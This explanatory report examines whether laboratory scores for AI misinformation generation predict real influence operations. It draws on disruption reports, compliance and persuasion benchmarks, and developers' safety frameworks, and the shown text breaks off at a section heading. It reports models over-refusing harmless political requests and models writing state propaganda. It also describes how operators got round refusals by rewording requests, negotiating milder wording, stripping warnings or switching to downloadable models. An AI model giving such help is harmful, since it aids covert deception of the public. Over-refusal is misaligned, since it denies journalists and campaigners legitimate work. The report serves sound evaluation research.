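# What Laboratory Misinformation-Generation Scores Predict about Real Influence Operations

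## Influence operations and the tests meant to predict them

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shape public opinion or political decisions while hiding who is behind it. Governments, companies and political groups ran such operations long before language models existed, using paid writers, front organisations and fake social media accounts. Language models can now do much of the writing and some of the management, so AI developers and outside researchers test how much a model would help. These tests score how often a model agrees to write propaganda, how good the text is, how well the model runs a campaign and how far its arguments shift opinion. It is harder to determine whether those scores predict what a real operation would achieve.

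An influence operation may use misinformation, disinformation, or neither. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intentions of the person sharing it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive.

In a hypothetical example, a small coastal country will vote in three months on whether to lease its main port to a foreign company. A rival bidder pays a marketing firm to campaign against the lease without revealing who hired it. The firm builds twelve websites that look like local newspapers and 300 social media accounts that appear to belong to residents. One article claims that the lease would close the fishing harbour. The firm made this up, so the article is disinformation. A fisherman who believes it and forwards it to his brother is spreading misinformation. Another article accurately describes an accident at a port that the foreign company runs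 elsewhere. This article is still part of the influence operation, because readers take it for local reporting and do not know who paid for it. A test that only checks whether a model will write falsehoods would miss it.

Definitions of influence operations differ slightly on borderline cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the AI developer's account of misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, covers efforts to deceive, distort or covertly influence, "typically while concealing the activity's origin, sponsorship, or coordination". Because of the word "typically", the definition can include state broadcasters, whose ownership is public even when the origin of a particular story is not.

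### Who runs them, and for what ends

The nine influence operations in Anthropic's report were run by very different people. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator with links to the Wagner Group's influence branch produced daily material for a local radio station. People working for Russian state media used Anthropic's model, Claude, to edit material for outlets such as Sputnik and RT. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, ran about 70 fabricated news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and changed their political slant according to who was paying. A single person in Bangladesh generated at least 1,500 headlines in favour of the Awami League, a party out of power, and Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved. Other operators worked for Iranian propaganda institutions or for an opposition movement in exile. Anthropic selected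 these as its most notable cases, so they show the range of operators but not how common each type is.

Many of these operators had goals other than changing people's beliefs. An Istanbul technology company sold a platform with about a thousand fake accounts, aimed mainly at Malaysia. One request on the platform was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account, where the goal was the inflated count itself. In another operation, someone cloned a real activist's account and used it to talk to his contacts inside Iran. The operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, which Claude refused to do. Clients also paid for smears against individuals.

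Persuasion scores have little bearing on aims like these. The activist's contacts had to mistake one person for another, not be persuaded by an argument. The marketing firm in the port case may care more about keeping its paying client than about the referendum, and a large number of published articles could be enough to satisfy the client.

### The steps of an operation

If the firm does want to influence the vote, it first needs several hundred articles and thousands of posts. It could get them from a commercial model, which might refuse, from a model that anyone can download, or from the four freelancers who wrote for it until last year. The content has to pass for the work of a local reporter, with the right street names and grievances. Someone or something has to run the accounts and outlets, which means publishing on schedule, keeping 300 invented residents consistent and answering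 replies. Real residents have to see the material, not just the firm's own accounts liking each other's posts. Some of those residents have to think differently about the lease than they otherwise would have, and the change has to last until voting day.

The effects of the later steps multiply. As an invented example, if 3,000 residents read the articles and 2 in every 100 of them turn against the lease, the firm has gained 60 opponents of the lease. If half of those return to their earlier view before the vote, it has 30. A model that lets the firm publish ten times as many articles adds no opponents unless some of the extra articles reach new readers or work better on existing ones.

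Each kind of laboratory score belongs to a particular step.

| Step | What the port operation needs | Laboratory score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obtaining content | A writer willing to produce it | Compliance rate: the share of harmful requests that a model carries out instead of refusing or correcting |
| Quality | Articles that pass for local news | Text quality: ratings by human readers or by an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output |
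| Running accounts and outlets | Weeks of coordinated posting | Campaign execution: how much of a simulated campaign a model completes |
| Reaching real people | Residents who see the articles | None that involves a real public |
| Changing beliefs | Residents who turn against the lease | Persuasiveness: the shift in view of a human participant, or of a simulated persuadee, a language model that plays the person to be persuaded |
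| The change lasting | Residents who still oppose it on voting day | Persuasiveness, if the tester asks again later |

The table has no entry for reach, which is a problem because every row below it depends on reach. A persuasion experiment avoids this problem by showing the message to every participant, which the port firm cannot do with its audience.

Each measurement is narrow. A compliance score, for example, measures only how often a model carries out a harmful request. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether recent models would argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any persuasion request. These results are useful evidence about the three companies'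 safeguards, but they probably reveal little about the port operation, because its articles about a lease look nothing like extremist recruitment and its managers can take a refused request to another supplier.

Different companies see different steps of a real operation. An AI company sees requests and drafts, often before anything is public, and Anthropic states that it can't see what happens after an operation goes live. A social media company usually sees an operation once the content is circulating. Neither observes what readers come to believe. Anthropic rates an operation's spread on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far content travels beyond its starting point.

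### What it means for a score to predict an outcome

A score predicts an outcome if knowing the score helps someone forecast the outcome. Psychologists call this predictive validity. To check it for a persuasiveness score, a researcher would need to compare several similar operations, each using a different model, and see whether the models with higher scores changed more minds. Reliability is a weaker property, which a test has if repeating it gives about the same result.

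A test can easily be reliable without predicting real results. Suppose graders give one model's port articles 90 out of 100 and another model's 70, and a second round of grading produces the same marks. If residents open neither set of articles, the outcome is the same. If anything scoring above 60 passes for a local newspaper, the extra 20 points don't help the firm. The graders may also have different tastes from the people who live near the port.

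*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) provides the best evidence that this happens with real tests. It adapts nine published automated methods to a common setup and runs them all on the same fifteen models. In one method, the model tries to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. In another, it argues for a false factual claim. Two of the methods come from OpenAI's earlier testing, including one in which the model plays a con artist asking for donations.

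The researchers first checked each method's reliability by splitting its test items in half and comparing the results. Eight of the nine methods reached 0.80 or more, where 1 is perfect consistency. The researchers then compared how those eight methods ranked the models. The average rank correlation between methods was 0.25, where 1 means two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Across all nine methods, seven different models took first place, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two methods and last on another.

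Random noise does not seem to explain the low correlation between the two methods. The standard correction for noise divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both methods have a reliability of 0.80 and the observed correlation is 0.25, the corrected correlation is about 0.31, well below the 0.7 or so that researchers commonly look for before they accept that two tests measure the same thing.

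Refusals explain part of the gap. Dementaviciute and colleagues counted a refused task as zero persuasion, and models that refused some tasks but not others lowered the agreement by about a quarter. A low score can therefore mean that a model argued badly or that it refused to argue, and the difference matters to an operator who can find a more willing model. The type of task also seems to matter, although with only eight methods the pattern is only suggestive. Methods based on honest argument agreed moderately with one another, while methods based on manipulation did not agree with them or with each other.

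There is no accepted true measure of persuasiveness, so the comparison cannot show which method is right, but it does limit how accurate the methods can be on average. A true ranking would order the fifteen models by how much each would help a real operation. If eight rankings have an average correlation of 0.25 with each other, their average correlation with the true ranking cannot exceed √((1 + 7 × 0.25) / 8), or about 0.59. They would reach that ceiling only if the little they have in common were exactly what matters in the field. One of the eight could still be an excellent predictor, but nobody knows which. The calculation covers only persuasiveness scores, and text quality or campaign scores might do better or worse.

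Checking a prediction also requires measuring the outcome, and good measurements are scarce. Wanless (2020), in *On Disinformation*, argues that assessing an operation's effect requires a baseline, a reason to connect the operation to a specific change, and a way of tracking that change in the audience. For the port operation, that would mean surveying residents beforehand, separating the effect of the articles from that of other events, such as a dock strike in the same month, and surveying the residents again. Operators rarely do this. Wanless describes Andrés Sepúlveda, an imprisoned Colombian operative who claimed to have worked on presidential elections in nine countries and judged success partly by how fast his planted rumours spread. Operators have an interest in sounding effective, and the reach figures that platforms publish can also exaggerate an operation's effect.

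### Who uses the scores

Companies and regulators use these scores mainly to decide whether a developer may release a model and with what safeguards. In the European Union, developers can voluntarily follow the 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to comply with the AI Act. The Code's rules on severe risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, apply to providers of the most advanced models. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The Code defines this as the risk that a model helps someone deliberately distort what people believe or do through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual. The target may be a large population or a few people who make high-stakes decisions.

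For manipulation, a signatory to the Code has to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then has to judge the risk acceptable before putting the model on the market. Evaluations must have internal validity (the result reflects what is being tested, not a flaw in the setup), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Existing persuasion scores can plausibly meet the reproducibility requirement, but they are weakest on external validity. Providers can choose among methods that include benchmarks, simulations and studies of human uplift, meaning how much more people achieve with a model than without it.

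Google DeepMind (2025) added a manipulation threshold to its safety rules in September 2025. The current wording is in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April 2026. That version was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if its interactions with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" where the stakes are high, and if additional severe harm could reasonably follow. Google treats the manipulation risk as acceptable for release if a model is below the threshold, but requires safeguards, a written safety case and internal approval before the external release of a model that reaches it.

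The condition about interactions fits a persuasive chatbot better than the port operation, whose readers see articles and never talk to the model. Google also measures additional harm against a world without generative AI, but the port firm's realistic alternative is probably another company's model. Google can account for this later, when it weighs the remaining risk and considers what other public models already do.

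Google labels its manipulation threshold exploratory but still applies it. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes a threshold assessment and independent external testing for manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026) also runs experiments on human participants that separate efficacy (whether a manipulation attempt works) from propensity (how often a model makes one). Anthropic has its own manipulation tiers.

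By contrast, Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, which governs its response to severe risks. Axios also reported that OpenAI's recent models had reached the "medium" level for persuasion. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI instead addresses persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. In May 2026, when it published a second document to meet EU and Californian law, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

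That second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and names influence operations as an example. It sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It gives none for manipulation, even though the EU Code calls for measurable tiers. The document is a public summary, so the version OpenAI gives to regulators may contain more. OpenAI's stated reason for the omission is that monitoring after release probably deals with these risks better than testing a model beforehand. This is partly right, because no test before release can show whether an operation finds an audience. But a developer can only monitor the use of its own services, and the port firm could run a downloaded model on its own computers.

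## Compliance scores and what refusals do to real operators

The port firm first needs its articles written. A compliance rate estimates how often a model would write them, and testers can measure it without recruiting human participants.

### How testers produce a compliance rate

A tester chooses claims or tasks and words each one as a request. The model answers each request, often several times because its answers vary. A person or an AI judge then sorts the answers, for example into refusals, corrections (the model points out that the claim is false), partial help (it writes the post but softens the claim or attaches a disclaimer) and full help. The tester decides which categories count as compliance and calculates the average.

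These choices can change the result a lot. In an invented example, a tester sends a model 100 requests for posts claiming that the port lease will close the fishing harbour. Half of the requests only ask for the post, and half also state that it should mislead voters.

| Type of request | Refusal | Correction | Partial help | Full help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
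| States the aim of misleading voters | 40 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

If only full help counts, the model complies with 40% of the plain requests, 4% of the other requests and 22% overall. If partial help counts too, the rates are 80%, 12% and 46%. The tester could therefore publish a rate as low as 4% or as high as 80% for the same model.

Real tests vary about as much. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models to deflect from a claim by using a fallacy, such as attacking the person who made it. The test combined 80 claims with seven ways of framing the request and produced 23,990 answers. Refusals depended much more on the framing than on the claim. Average refusal rates ranged from 19.3% to 30.3% across claims, while GPT-5.5 refused 32.8% of plain requests, 100% of requests that began by mentioning a political campaign, and 0% under another framing. If a test's prompts state a suspicious purpose,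 it may mostly measure how a model reacts to that statement.

A yes-or-no grade can also miss differences in how models comply. In Kanke's results, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused similar shares of requests (47.3% and 52.8%), but when Claude complied, it nearly always named the fallacy it was using. Only 0.3% of its answers contained a fallacy with no label or serious disclaimer, compared with 14.4% for GPT-5.5. The label would help a student who is learning to spot bad arguments, but the port firm would just delete it. Kanke used two AI judges and no human checked their classifications, so the finer categories are provisional.

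Another option is to grade how harmful each answer is. Schlicht (2024), in *Evaluating the propensity of generative AI for producing harmful disinformation*, scored answers from three chatbots from 0 to 4, with one point each for containing the false claim, lacking a disclaimer, bringing in a well-known person and bringing in a well-known organisation. Unlike a refusal rate, this score separates a realistic fake news story from obvious fiction. However, it gives the four features equal weight, while an operator might value some more than others.

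Even a clear refusal may come from a filter rather than the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusals written by the model from blocks by two filters, one that checks the request and one that checks the finished answer. On a set of harmless prompts that often trigger refusals, the provider's filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Almost three quarters of the apparent refusals therefore came from the filter, which the provider can change without changing the model.

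### InfoOps Bench

The most relevant compliance test for influence operations uses claims that states are actually spreading. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, tested 17 models from eight providers in July 2026. (An earlier benchmark, DisElect, covers only election disinformation.)

Their monitoring system collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and officials' accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. Software extracts individual claims and merges repeats. One language model then rates from 1 to 10 how harmful each claim would be if it were false and many citizens believed it, and a second checks the claim against mainstream news and fact-checking sites. Each week, the researchers sample 50 high-harm claims that the second model did not rate as true for the test.

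Quelle and colleagues describe their source material as more than 2,100 information operations. Each seems closer to a single tracked claim than to a campaign with its own staff and accounts, and some of the outlets are openly state-owned. The test covers a wide range of propaganda, but not necessarily 2,100 covert campaigns.

Each model receives every claim in four framings. The simplest asks for a social media post, while the most elaborate gives the model a role such as news influencer or campaigner. None mentions disinformation or where the claim came from. An AI judge then checks whether the answer contains a usable post, whether the claim is still in it, and whether the model made the claim more harmful, kept it as it was or softened it. An answer counts as compliance only if the model kept the claim as it was or made it more harmful. The judge matched human graders on compliance 92.3%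 of the time and on severity 84.6%.

The table shows seven of the 17 models. The last two columns come from control tests that use factual claims.

| Model (developer) | Complied, state-backed claims | Softened the claim | Complied, harmless political claims | Complied, claims critical of China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9.0% | 2.7% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 13.2% | 20.0% | 70% | 83% |
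| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 25.3% | 13.7% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.5% | 35.4% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 66.6% | 4.6% | 96% | 18% |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | 75.6% | 8.7% | 99% | 92% |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 90.7% | 6.9% | 96% | 98% |

Haiku had the lowest compliance rate of the 17 models, and Ministral 14B had the highest. A model's developer seems to affect compliance more than its size does, since Mistral's three models all complied about 90% of the time although the largest is nearly five times the size of the smallest. Newer models do not always comply less often. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13.2% of requests, while its predecessor, Opus 4.8, complied with about 3%.

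In more than 60% of their answers, the Mistral models made the claim more harmful than requested, for instance by inventing details. GPT-5.6 Sol never did this, but it always wrote some kind of post. If softened claims counted as compliance, its rate would rise from 44.5% to 79.9%, moving it from below the Gemini and DeepSeek models to above all of them. It is not obvious which count is better, because a softened claim that the lease "could disrupt" fishing might serve the port firm as well as the original lie, or better if residents find it easier to believe.

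The plain request for a post produced the highest compliance, which weakens the case that safeguards at least stop unsophisticated operators. The result also fits Kanke's finding that wording matters, although the two tests involve different tasks.

The control tests help explain why models refuse. In the first, Quelle and colleagues used 50 harmless claims, such as the fact that France hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics. Haiku complied with only 70% of these, partly because it added advice about journalism ethics that the judge counted as softening the claim. Some of its good score therefore reflects general caution about political posts. The Mistral models' compliance rates for propaganda and harmless facts differed by only 5 to 8 percentage points.

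The second control used 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, for example about the mass detention of Uyghurs. Compared with the harmless claims, compliance fell by 55 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 64 for Kimi K3 and 78 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but by only 7 for GLM 5.2, the fourth Chinese model. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical requests to Kimi K3. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) similarly found that DeepSeek explicitly refused 90.3% of requests about China and 11.1% of requests about other countries.

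Kimi K3 has the fourth-lowest compliance rate on state-backed claims, but some of its refusals may come from political censorship rather than from recognising propaganda. Such censorship would block an operator's requests to criticise Beijing but probably not requests to invent stories about a fishing harbour, so it offers the port country little protection.

The same model can look strict in one test and permissive in another. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) tested ten models on requests to write posts supporting 540 fabricated claims. Claude Opus 5 refused 3 of them (0.6%), Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 (2.4%), and the other eight models refused none. Yet on InfoOps Bench, Sonnet 5 complied only 10% of the time. The two tests use different claims, and the first counts only explicit refusals, so a post that corrected or softened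 the claim would not count as one. Anyone who quotes a compliance rate for Claude therefore needs to say what the request was.

InfoOps Bench is also limited by its English-only prompts, since safeguards are often weaker in other languages. Its sample is smaller for the newest models, which have about 1,100 graded answers each, compared with 6,200 for the Mistral models.

### Attempts to persuade, and chatbots that mislead their own users

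InfoOps Bench covers single posts. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tests conversations. In its Attempt to Persuade Eval, a model is instructed to convince someone of a statement and then talks to a simulated persuadee that starts out doubting it. A second model labels each message as an attempt to persuade or not, and a third identifies refusals. The score does not depend on whether the persuadee changes its mind. The researchers chose this design because an argument that fails on one person may work on another, and because they could not ethically try to recruit real people into terrorism.

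The test has 600 statements in six categories, from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and violent crimes. Every model tried to persuade on all the harmless statements. In the most harmful category, the results depended heavily on the form of the request. GPT-4o refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with 100 seriously harmful acts, but when they told it to persuade someone else to commit those acts, it tried in 59 cases. A developer that tested only direct requests would have recorded a perfect score and missed a large gap in its safeguards.

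The grading holds up fairly well. The AI judge agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample chosen to include difficult cases. When four other models were used as judges instead, GPT-4o's attempt rate on the most harmful topics stayed between 56% and 65%. The judge was much worse at rating how strongly a message tried to persuade, so the researchers scored only whether it tried.

The low rates that Kowal and colleagues reported for GPT and Claude in February 2026 come from the most harmful category alone. On conspiracy theories, which are much closer to what influence operations publish, and on arguments for undermining human control of AI, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20% of the time. Settings also affected the results, with Gemini 3 Pro attempting persuasion on about 90% of the extreme topics when set to reason briefly and on about 25% when set to reason at length.

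These tests differ from audits of whether chatbots repeat false claims to ordinary users, though news reports sometimes treat the two as equivalent. In one such audit, the *Monthly AI Misinformation Monitor*, NewsGuard tests ten leading chatbots against its catalogue of false news claims. NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* reports that the leading chatbots gave Russian disinformation in one of every five responses to one set of prompts. NewsGuard sells data meant to fix this problem, so it has an interest in the result.

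Such an audit tests whether a model misleads its user, while a misuse evaluation tests whether it helps a user mislead others. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Schlicht asked GPT-4o, Copilot and Gemini directly whether 50 false claims were true. The models identified the claims as false or declined to answer in every case but one, which GPT-4o got wrong. GPT-4o still produced the most harmful disinformation when Schlicht asked it to write articles supporting the same claims.

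### What operators did after a refusal

The clearest case of a refused operator comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month, and ChatGPT refused. The six-part plan included negative comments about Takaichi, complaints about the cost of living and accusations of far-right links.

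At the end of October the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the six original themes, all except positive comments about Inner Mongolia. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes on several platforms from late October onwards, which did not appear to come from its models. The refusal therefore delayed the operation by two weeks at most, and possibly not at all. The operation reached few people, but nothing suggests that the refusal was the reason.

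Anthropic describes similar episodes. After Claude refused to name real people as militants in the Central African Republic, the operator switched to a framing that relied on anonymous sources. The same operator used Claude to score radio staff partly on their political loyalty, and kept the scoring after Claude flagged the political element. In the Malaysian case, Claude refused or partly refused several requests, including after it recognised a fabricated dossier as material for political defamation, but the operator negotiated milder wording and continued. An operator working for Russian state media told Claude to remove its warnings that claims were unverified, which illustrates why partial help is hard to grade.

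None of these refusals ended an operation, but some may have prevented harm. If the anonymous-source version in the Central African Republic left out the names, the refusal may have kept people from being arrested or killed. A compliance rate would count that refusal the same as a refusal to write a slogan.

These cases are also a biased sample. OpenAI and Anthropic can describe operators who kept using the service after a refusal, but those who gave up after the first refusal or moved permanently to another model would probably never appear in a takedown report. The reports show that refusals often fail to stop determined operators, but we can't tell from them how many less determined operators are deterred.

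### Ordinary tasks and other models

Much of what operators ask for does not look harmful. The Kenyan operator in Anthropic's report had already decided on the political messages and used Claude to turn them into batches of 50 posts that sounded spontaneous. The operator used the same template to promote retail brands. An employee of a Russian state broadcaster used Claude for screen captions, voiceover scripts and short headlines. In OpenAI's report, a user connected to Rybar, a Russian network with a large Telegram following, had ChatGPT translate a list of services that included running social media accounts and a network of amplifiers.

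Legitimate newsrooms and marketing agencies make many of the same requests every day. Distinguishing their requests from an operator's requires information about who is asking and where the text will appear, and a single prompt often includes neither. If the port firm asks for a clearer version of its accurate article about the accident, the text contains no false claim for a model to refuse.

This probably explains why Anthropic's models have the three lowest compliance rates on InfoOps Bench but were still used in nine influence operations. The LKM network, for example, used Claude to write original stories and rewrite real ones. Some of the operations may have used older models than the ones in the benchmark. Developers could make their models refuse more political work, but Haiku already fails to comply with 30% of requests about harmless political facts, and much of the harm would fall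 on journalists and campaigners.

Operators can also take refused requests to another model. Suppose the port firm wants 400 false articles. Its first model complies with 10% of the requests and writes 40. Its second complies with 80% and, if the two models' refusals are unrelated, writes 288 of the remaining 360, for a total of 328. The second model alone would have written 320, so the first model's strict safeguards did little except take up the firm's time.

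The average compliance rate across all models is a poor guide to what an operator can get. A better guide is the rate for the most compliant model that writes well enough for the job. On InfoOps Bench, Gemma 4 31B and GLM 5.2 complied with 78.3% and 75.6% of requests. Anyone can download these two models, and Lukasz Olejnik's blog describes a simulated operation that ran on both.

Some evidence suggests that real operators switch or combine models. The user who targeted Takaichi reported that teams in one Chinese province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own computers, although OpenAI could not confirm this. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about banned users returning to its platform, which suggests that the operators used both companies' models.

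But models are not perfect substitutes for one another. The operator in Bangladesh went through 29 Claude accounts instead of moving to a downloadable model. The Iranian operators went to some trouble to use Claude even though Anthropic blocks access from Iran. These operators may have valued Claude's writing in Bengali or Persian, or just found it convenient. Either way, losing access to a preferred model seems to hinder some operators at least a little.

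### Delay, cost and detection

Refusals could still be useful if they slow operators down or help companies find them. An operator who is refused has to reword the request, hire a writer or set up another model, and the result may be worse. This is probably a minor nuisance for a provincial team that claimed 300 staff, but frequent refusals could be a serious problem for the one-person operation in Bangladesh, which used software to request headlines and stories in fixed batches.

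There is little evidence of how much time and effort refusals add for operators. The Malaysian operator clearly spent extra effort negotiating with Claude, but Anthropic doesn't estimate the time lost. The Takaichi case gives only an upper limit of about two weeks. A good estimate would require comparing similar operators who faced more and fewer refusals, and no study here does that.

The evidence on detection is better, but it mostly concerns requests rather than refusals. Anthropic says that planning a campaign, choosing targets and writing material all produce signals its systems can detect. It found seven of its nine influence cases through its own detection or investigations and two through outside tips, and it does not credit a refusal with starting any of them. A refused request could be a strong signal, since the operator has asked for something openly harmful, but this is only a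 reasonable guess.

In the Takaichi case, the most useful information came from work that ChatGPT agreed to do. The status reports named hashtags, which investigators then found on public platforms. One account that used one of these hashtags had earlier attacked a Chinese dissident and a human rights group. Other details in the prompts led to a website that OpenAI had already linked to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation. If the refusal in October had driven the user away for good, OpenAI would have learned much less.

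A refusal withholds help from an operator, but it may also push them towards a downloaded model that no company monitors. Developers could find out how often this happens from their own records, which outside researchers do not have. They could check whether accounts they later banned had been refused first, whether those refusals led to the bans, and how many suspicious accounts became inactive after a refusal.

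## Text quality scores and AI-written propaganda in use

The port firm's articles must also pass for a local reporter's work. Testers have four main ways to measure whether a model's text is good enough, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Fluency ratings cover grammar and readability. In *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities*, Macko (2026) had three language models grade social media posts in ten languages, giving 1 point for acceptable language, 0.5 for partly acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. In detection tasks, readers judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Credibility ratings measure whether readers think the content is true or the outlet trustworthy. Persona consistency is how closely an account's posts match its supposed owner, such as a retired fisherman who distrusts foreign companies.

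### What a score of 50% means

In one kind of detection task, the reader chats with a person and a model at the same time, then tries to pick out the person. Guessing is right half the time, so readers who pick the model in 50% of trials can't tell it from a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) told GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 to adopt a humanlike persona, and participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Llama 3.1 56% of the time. GPT-4o, without that instruction, scored 21%, slightly below ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4o writes far better than ELIZA, so the score partly reflects how the testers prompted the model.

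In other studies, readers label one text at a time. To interpret a score of 50%, we then also need to know how often the same readers label human text as human. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants labelled AI-altered posts as human 50% of the time (275 of 551 labels) and human-written posts as human 75% of the time (144 of 192). They could tell the two apart to some extent, but tended to assume that a person had written each post.

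A text can also pass for human without being believed. In the LinkedIn study, posts altered by a small Gemma model were harder to detect than those altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6, yet readers rated them as less trustworthy. In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026), 27,000 people in 27 European countries rated headlines about the war in Ukraine on a four-point scale, without being told who wrote them. Average ratings differed much more between real and fake news (2.60 and 2.15) than between AI-generated and human-written headlines (2.40 and 2.34).

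A text can also persuade readers who know that a machine wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about little-debated policies, such as paying college athletes. On average, support moved by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it. The change in support did not differ significantly between participants who saw the AI label and those who saw none.

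This result probably applies better to the port firm's articles than to the posts by its invented residents. The messages in the experiment relied on evidence, which a reader can weigh without knowing the author. A post from a fisherman who says he will lose his mooring will do little to persuade readers who suspect he doesn't exist. Sounding human isn't enough to make such a post convincing, because a human writer paid to work from abroad might still get the name of the harbour wrong.

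### DisElect and the models that followed

DisElect is the best-known test of whether election propaganda passes for human writing. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, first posted it in 2024. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes its two parts, a refusal test and a set of experiments on human readers.

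The refusal test has 2,200 requests for news stories, account biographies, posts and replies. Half concern false voting information in British towns, and the other half concern real members of parliament, for instance accusing one of misusing campaign funds. Only three of the 13 models (Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro) refused more than 10% of the requests in any part of the test. These three refused more often when asked to write in a right-wing voice, and Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some ordinary election questions.

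In the reader experiments, 2,340 people in the UK labelled texts as written by a human or an AI. At each of the four stages, a participant saw 15 texts from one model and 15 by human researchers. Williams and colleagues defined a model's "humanness" as the share of times participants labelled its texts "human". Nine models scored above 50%, including Llama 3 at 62% and Gemini at 59%. Both also scored higher than the human-written texts shown beside them.

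Beating the human texts is less impressive than it sounds. Participants probably expected about half of the texts to be human. If they label half of the texts human, and 62% of the model's texts get that label, only 38% of the human texts can get it. Any model that scores above 50% would then automatically beat the human writers. Williams and colleagues found nearly this pattern, with a correlation of −0.92 between the model and human scores, and they acknowledge that the design partly explains it.

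The scores also did not track general ability well. GPT-4 did about as well as Flan-T5, a small model from 2022. Llama 2 lost points because some of its texts were refusals, which readers easily recognised as AI-written. The models did worst on local content, averaging 44% on a false change of election date in London, where all the participants lived, compared with 53% and 48% on the two experiments about a member of parliament. Of the three tasks, the London one is the most similar to the port operation.

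Refusal results have changed more than quality results with later models. Models rarely refused requests in DisElect, whereas some developers' models now carry out only a small share of the requests in InfoOps Bench. The size of the change is uncertain because the two tests use different requests and grading. Ordinary readers already took text from DisElect's best models for human writing, and newer models also pass as human in live conversation and in languages with fewer speakers.

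### Personas on small models

The firm's 300 invented residents also have to stay in character. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested this with four models small enough to run on a good home computer, one of them built into the Chrome browser. He wrote eight personas, each with a political position, style and tone, and had every model reply as each persona to 180 discussions from a Reddit debate forum. Half of the 11,520 replies answered the original post and half answered a counter-argument.

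An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 on style, tone and political stance, and the persona fidelity score is the average of the three. The models averaged between about 3.9 and 4.4, and none refused any requests. The persona affected fidelity more than the choice of model, which explained at most about 5% of the variation. When the judge could also see the discussion, scores rose by up to 0.47 points for an encouraging moderate persona and fell by up to 0.59 for a sarcastic right-wing one.

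When the extreme personas had to answer a counter-argument, the share of their replies that the judge graded as strongly ideological rose from 42–64%, depending on the model, to 69–85%. Olejnik suggests that such unvarying behaviour might help investigators recognise automated accounts.

No human checked the scores, and the judge was the same Qwen model that wrote a quarter of the replies. A larger problem for the port firm is that the judge compared each short reply with the persona's description, not with the persona's other replies, so a resident who mentioned having two children on Monday and none on Friday would lose no points. The scores therefore don't measure whether a model can keep such details consistent for three months. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that the use of small models in real coordinated campaigns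 remains untested.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

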